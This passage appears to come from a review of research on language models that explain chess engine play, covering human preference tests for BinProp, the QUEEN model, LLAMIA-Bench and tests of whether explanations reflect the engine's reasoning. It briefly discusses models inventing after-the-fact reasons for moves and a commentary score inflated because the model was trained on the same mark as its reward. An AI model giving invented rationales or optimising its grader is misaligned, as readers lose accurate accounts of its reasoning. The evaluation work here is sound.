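Press and Golubev asked 15 titled chess players to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions, with one explanation from BinProp and one from direct prompting of the same model. The players, who didn't know which method produced which explanation, chose the one that better explained why a position was better for White or Black. They made 232 judgements. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

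| Explanation preferred | All questions (232 judgements) | Questions with at least 75% agreement (133) | Unanimous questions (71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinProp's | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) |
| The one with the higher generalisation score | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50%, so the players may have had no real preference for it. The rising percentages are weaker support than they look, because leaving out questions people disagreed on tends to enlarge any majority. The evidence that players prefer explanations with higher generalisation scores is slightly stronger, but two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time.

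The players' choices mainly show which explanation sounds right to an expert, though an expert is at least likely to notice a false one. The generalisation score is a more direct test of truth because it measures whether a feature goes with an advantage in positions the model hasn't seen. But it tests only the program, not the wording, which BinProp produces afterwards. A script first records facts that made the program return true, such as which squares a bishop attacks. A language model then rewrites these facts as readable text, and the script checks the claims it can against the board.

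Neither test shows that the explanations help anyone play. Plans written with Cui and colleagues' method had helped the students, but such plans scored only 2.4% for generalisation when Fable 5 wrote them. The plans describe what to do in one position, which earns no credit on this test.

### QUEEN, a language model that plays and explains

The systems described so far rely on a separate engine for their chess. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a language model that chooses its own moves and explains them. It combines a small general language model with a Leela network, which plays strong chess but produces no text. Extra layers between the two let the language model use the Leela network's internal numbers as it writes.

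The researchers first trained these layers with questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a certain file or which could give check after a series of moves. They then showed QUEEN several thousand explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol to teach it the format. At that stage its playing strength was 1782 on the Lichess scale.

Further training adapted AlphaZero's idea of learning from search. In each round, QUEEN worked through hundreds of thousands of positions as follows:

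1. It wrote an explanation that suggested three moves.
2. It wrote a fresh explanation of each of the three resulting positions. If one of these contained a serious mistake, the process started again from that position.
3. Another language model combined the three explanations into one for the original position, including why the best move was better than the other two.
4. If the new explanation's main line was better than the old one's according to Stockfish, it became training material.

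QUEEN thereby learned to write immediately what had previously taken it several steps of analysis. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, falling only in the fifth round, from 2539 to 2434. Each rating comes from only 32 games against engines, so that drop may be chance and the final rating could be off by a good deal, but the overall improvement is too large to be luck.

A better player is at least less likely to explain a bad move. In 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's first move was free of serious error 97.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% for Gemini and 86.8% for Sol. Its lead was smaller for complete lines, 66.6% of which had no serious error, compared with 63.0% for Gemini and 61.5% for Sol.

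To judge the text itself, Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also saw Stockfish's analysis. It gave marks from 1 to 5.

| Model | Soundness of the moves discussed | Truth of the chess concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |

QUEEN scored as well as Sol on the moves it discussed but much worse on concepts, where even Luna, a far weaker player, scored higher. Under the marking instructions, a 3 for concepts means an explanation is broadly correct but contains serious false claims about patterns or themes. In a sample explanation, QUEEN made the elementary mistake of saying that a black knight on f8 was still on its starting square, when Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

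The training method probably explains this. Stockfish rejected explanations with bad moves, but nothing comparable checked the rest of the text, so a false remark about a fork or an undeveloped piece could survive each round as long as the moves were good. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread this way.

The fluency mark falls under the first standard, and the other two marks fall under the second. The judging is weak because Sol marked its own explanations and those of a model it had helped to train. Bhaskar and colleagues report no human ratings and no test of whether QUEEN's explanations improve anyone's play.

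### What gets lost between an engine and a language model

A language model that receives only a list of moves and scores from an engine may miss some of the engine's information. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*. Their benchmark, LLAMIA-Bench, has six chess tasks for language models that consult a chess network. The models must predict human moves under ordinary and unusual conditions, judge how difficult and how interesting people find a puzzle, explain single moves, and comment on whole games.

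The researchers trained two versions of the same language model with access to Leela's network. Both could query the network about any position and received its leading moves and evaluations as text. One version, LLAMIA, also received a set of numbers derived from the network's internal activations.

| Task | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves predicted, ordinary games | 45% | 53% |
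| Puzzle difficulty (rank correlation with people's results) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Puzzle interest (rank correlation with people's votes) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explanations of single moves (word overlap with human ones, out of 100) | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Commentary on whole games (marks from a language model, 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The text-only version could barely identify which puzzles people find interesting, presumably because a few moves and scores reveal little about surprise or elegance. It also did much worse at commentary. The mark of 0.75 probably overstates LLAMIA's ability, though, because it was trained with the same kind of mark as its reward. The text-only version had the same reward, so comparing the two is fairer than relying on either mark alone.

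Twelve human players rated at least 1700 compared commentaries from the two versions and preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2% of 180 judgements. They rated LLAMIA's commentary higher on both accuracy and strategic insight, with a larger difference in insight. Harini and colleagues infer that text adequately conveys what is happening on the board but loses much of why a move is strong. LLAMIA's commentary may instead only sound more insightful. Its higher accuracy ratings count somewhat against this explanation, but nobody tested whether readers played better after reading the commentary.

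### Whether the words match the engine's calculation

The hardest standard to test is whether an explanation reflects what the engine computed. Descriptions from Cui and colleagues' method meet part of it, because the tree records the moves the engine would play and anyone can compare the text with the tree. But the tree doesn't show why the engine rates the final positions above others, so if the language model adds that White's king is safer there, it is giving its own interpretation.

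Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning. They found that sets of motifs with higher scores more often match Stockfish's ranking of two continuations. But motifs can predict Stockfish's rankings without playing any part in how it produces them.

Bhaskar and colleagues were concerned that QUEEN might simply copy the Leela network's choice and invent a reason for it, so they tested it in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1% and a different move in 14.7%. QUEEN therefore isn't just repeating Leela, but its text often can't explain Leela's choice, because QUEEN chose a different move. The test also doesn't show that the reasons QUEEN gives led to its own move.

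Harini and colleagues' controls come somewhat closer. When they shuffled the numbers from Leela's activations, LLAMIA's results fell towards those of the text-only version. When they trained a model on numbers from a simple encoding of the board, its commentary scored only 0.29. The network's internal state therefore affects what LLAMIA writes. But it may only make the commentary better informed, and the reason given for a move may not be the one that led the network to choose it.

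A more direct test would be to shift the network's activations, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's. If the explanation is that a move is best because it exposes the enemy king, researchers could alter the activations for king safety. If the network's rating of the move did not change, the explanation would be doubtful. For some moves, researchers might find no single feature that matters, since a winning move need not have a short justification.

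A club player who wants to win more games may not care about any of this as long as the advice works, but it matters much more to someone who hopes to learn what a superhuman program has discovered and people haven't. Language models learned to talk about chess from human writing, so they readily explain a new idea in terms of old ones, though BinProp does let them propose rules that no book contains. One such rule, from the model GLM-5.2, is true when the player is at least two points ahead, counting only the pieces between c3 and f6. It is true more often in good positions than in bad ones, but a player would have trouble explaining why, and nobody has shown that Stockfish's network relies on anything like it.
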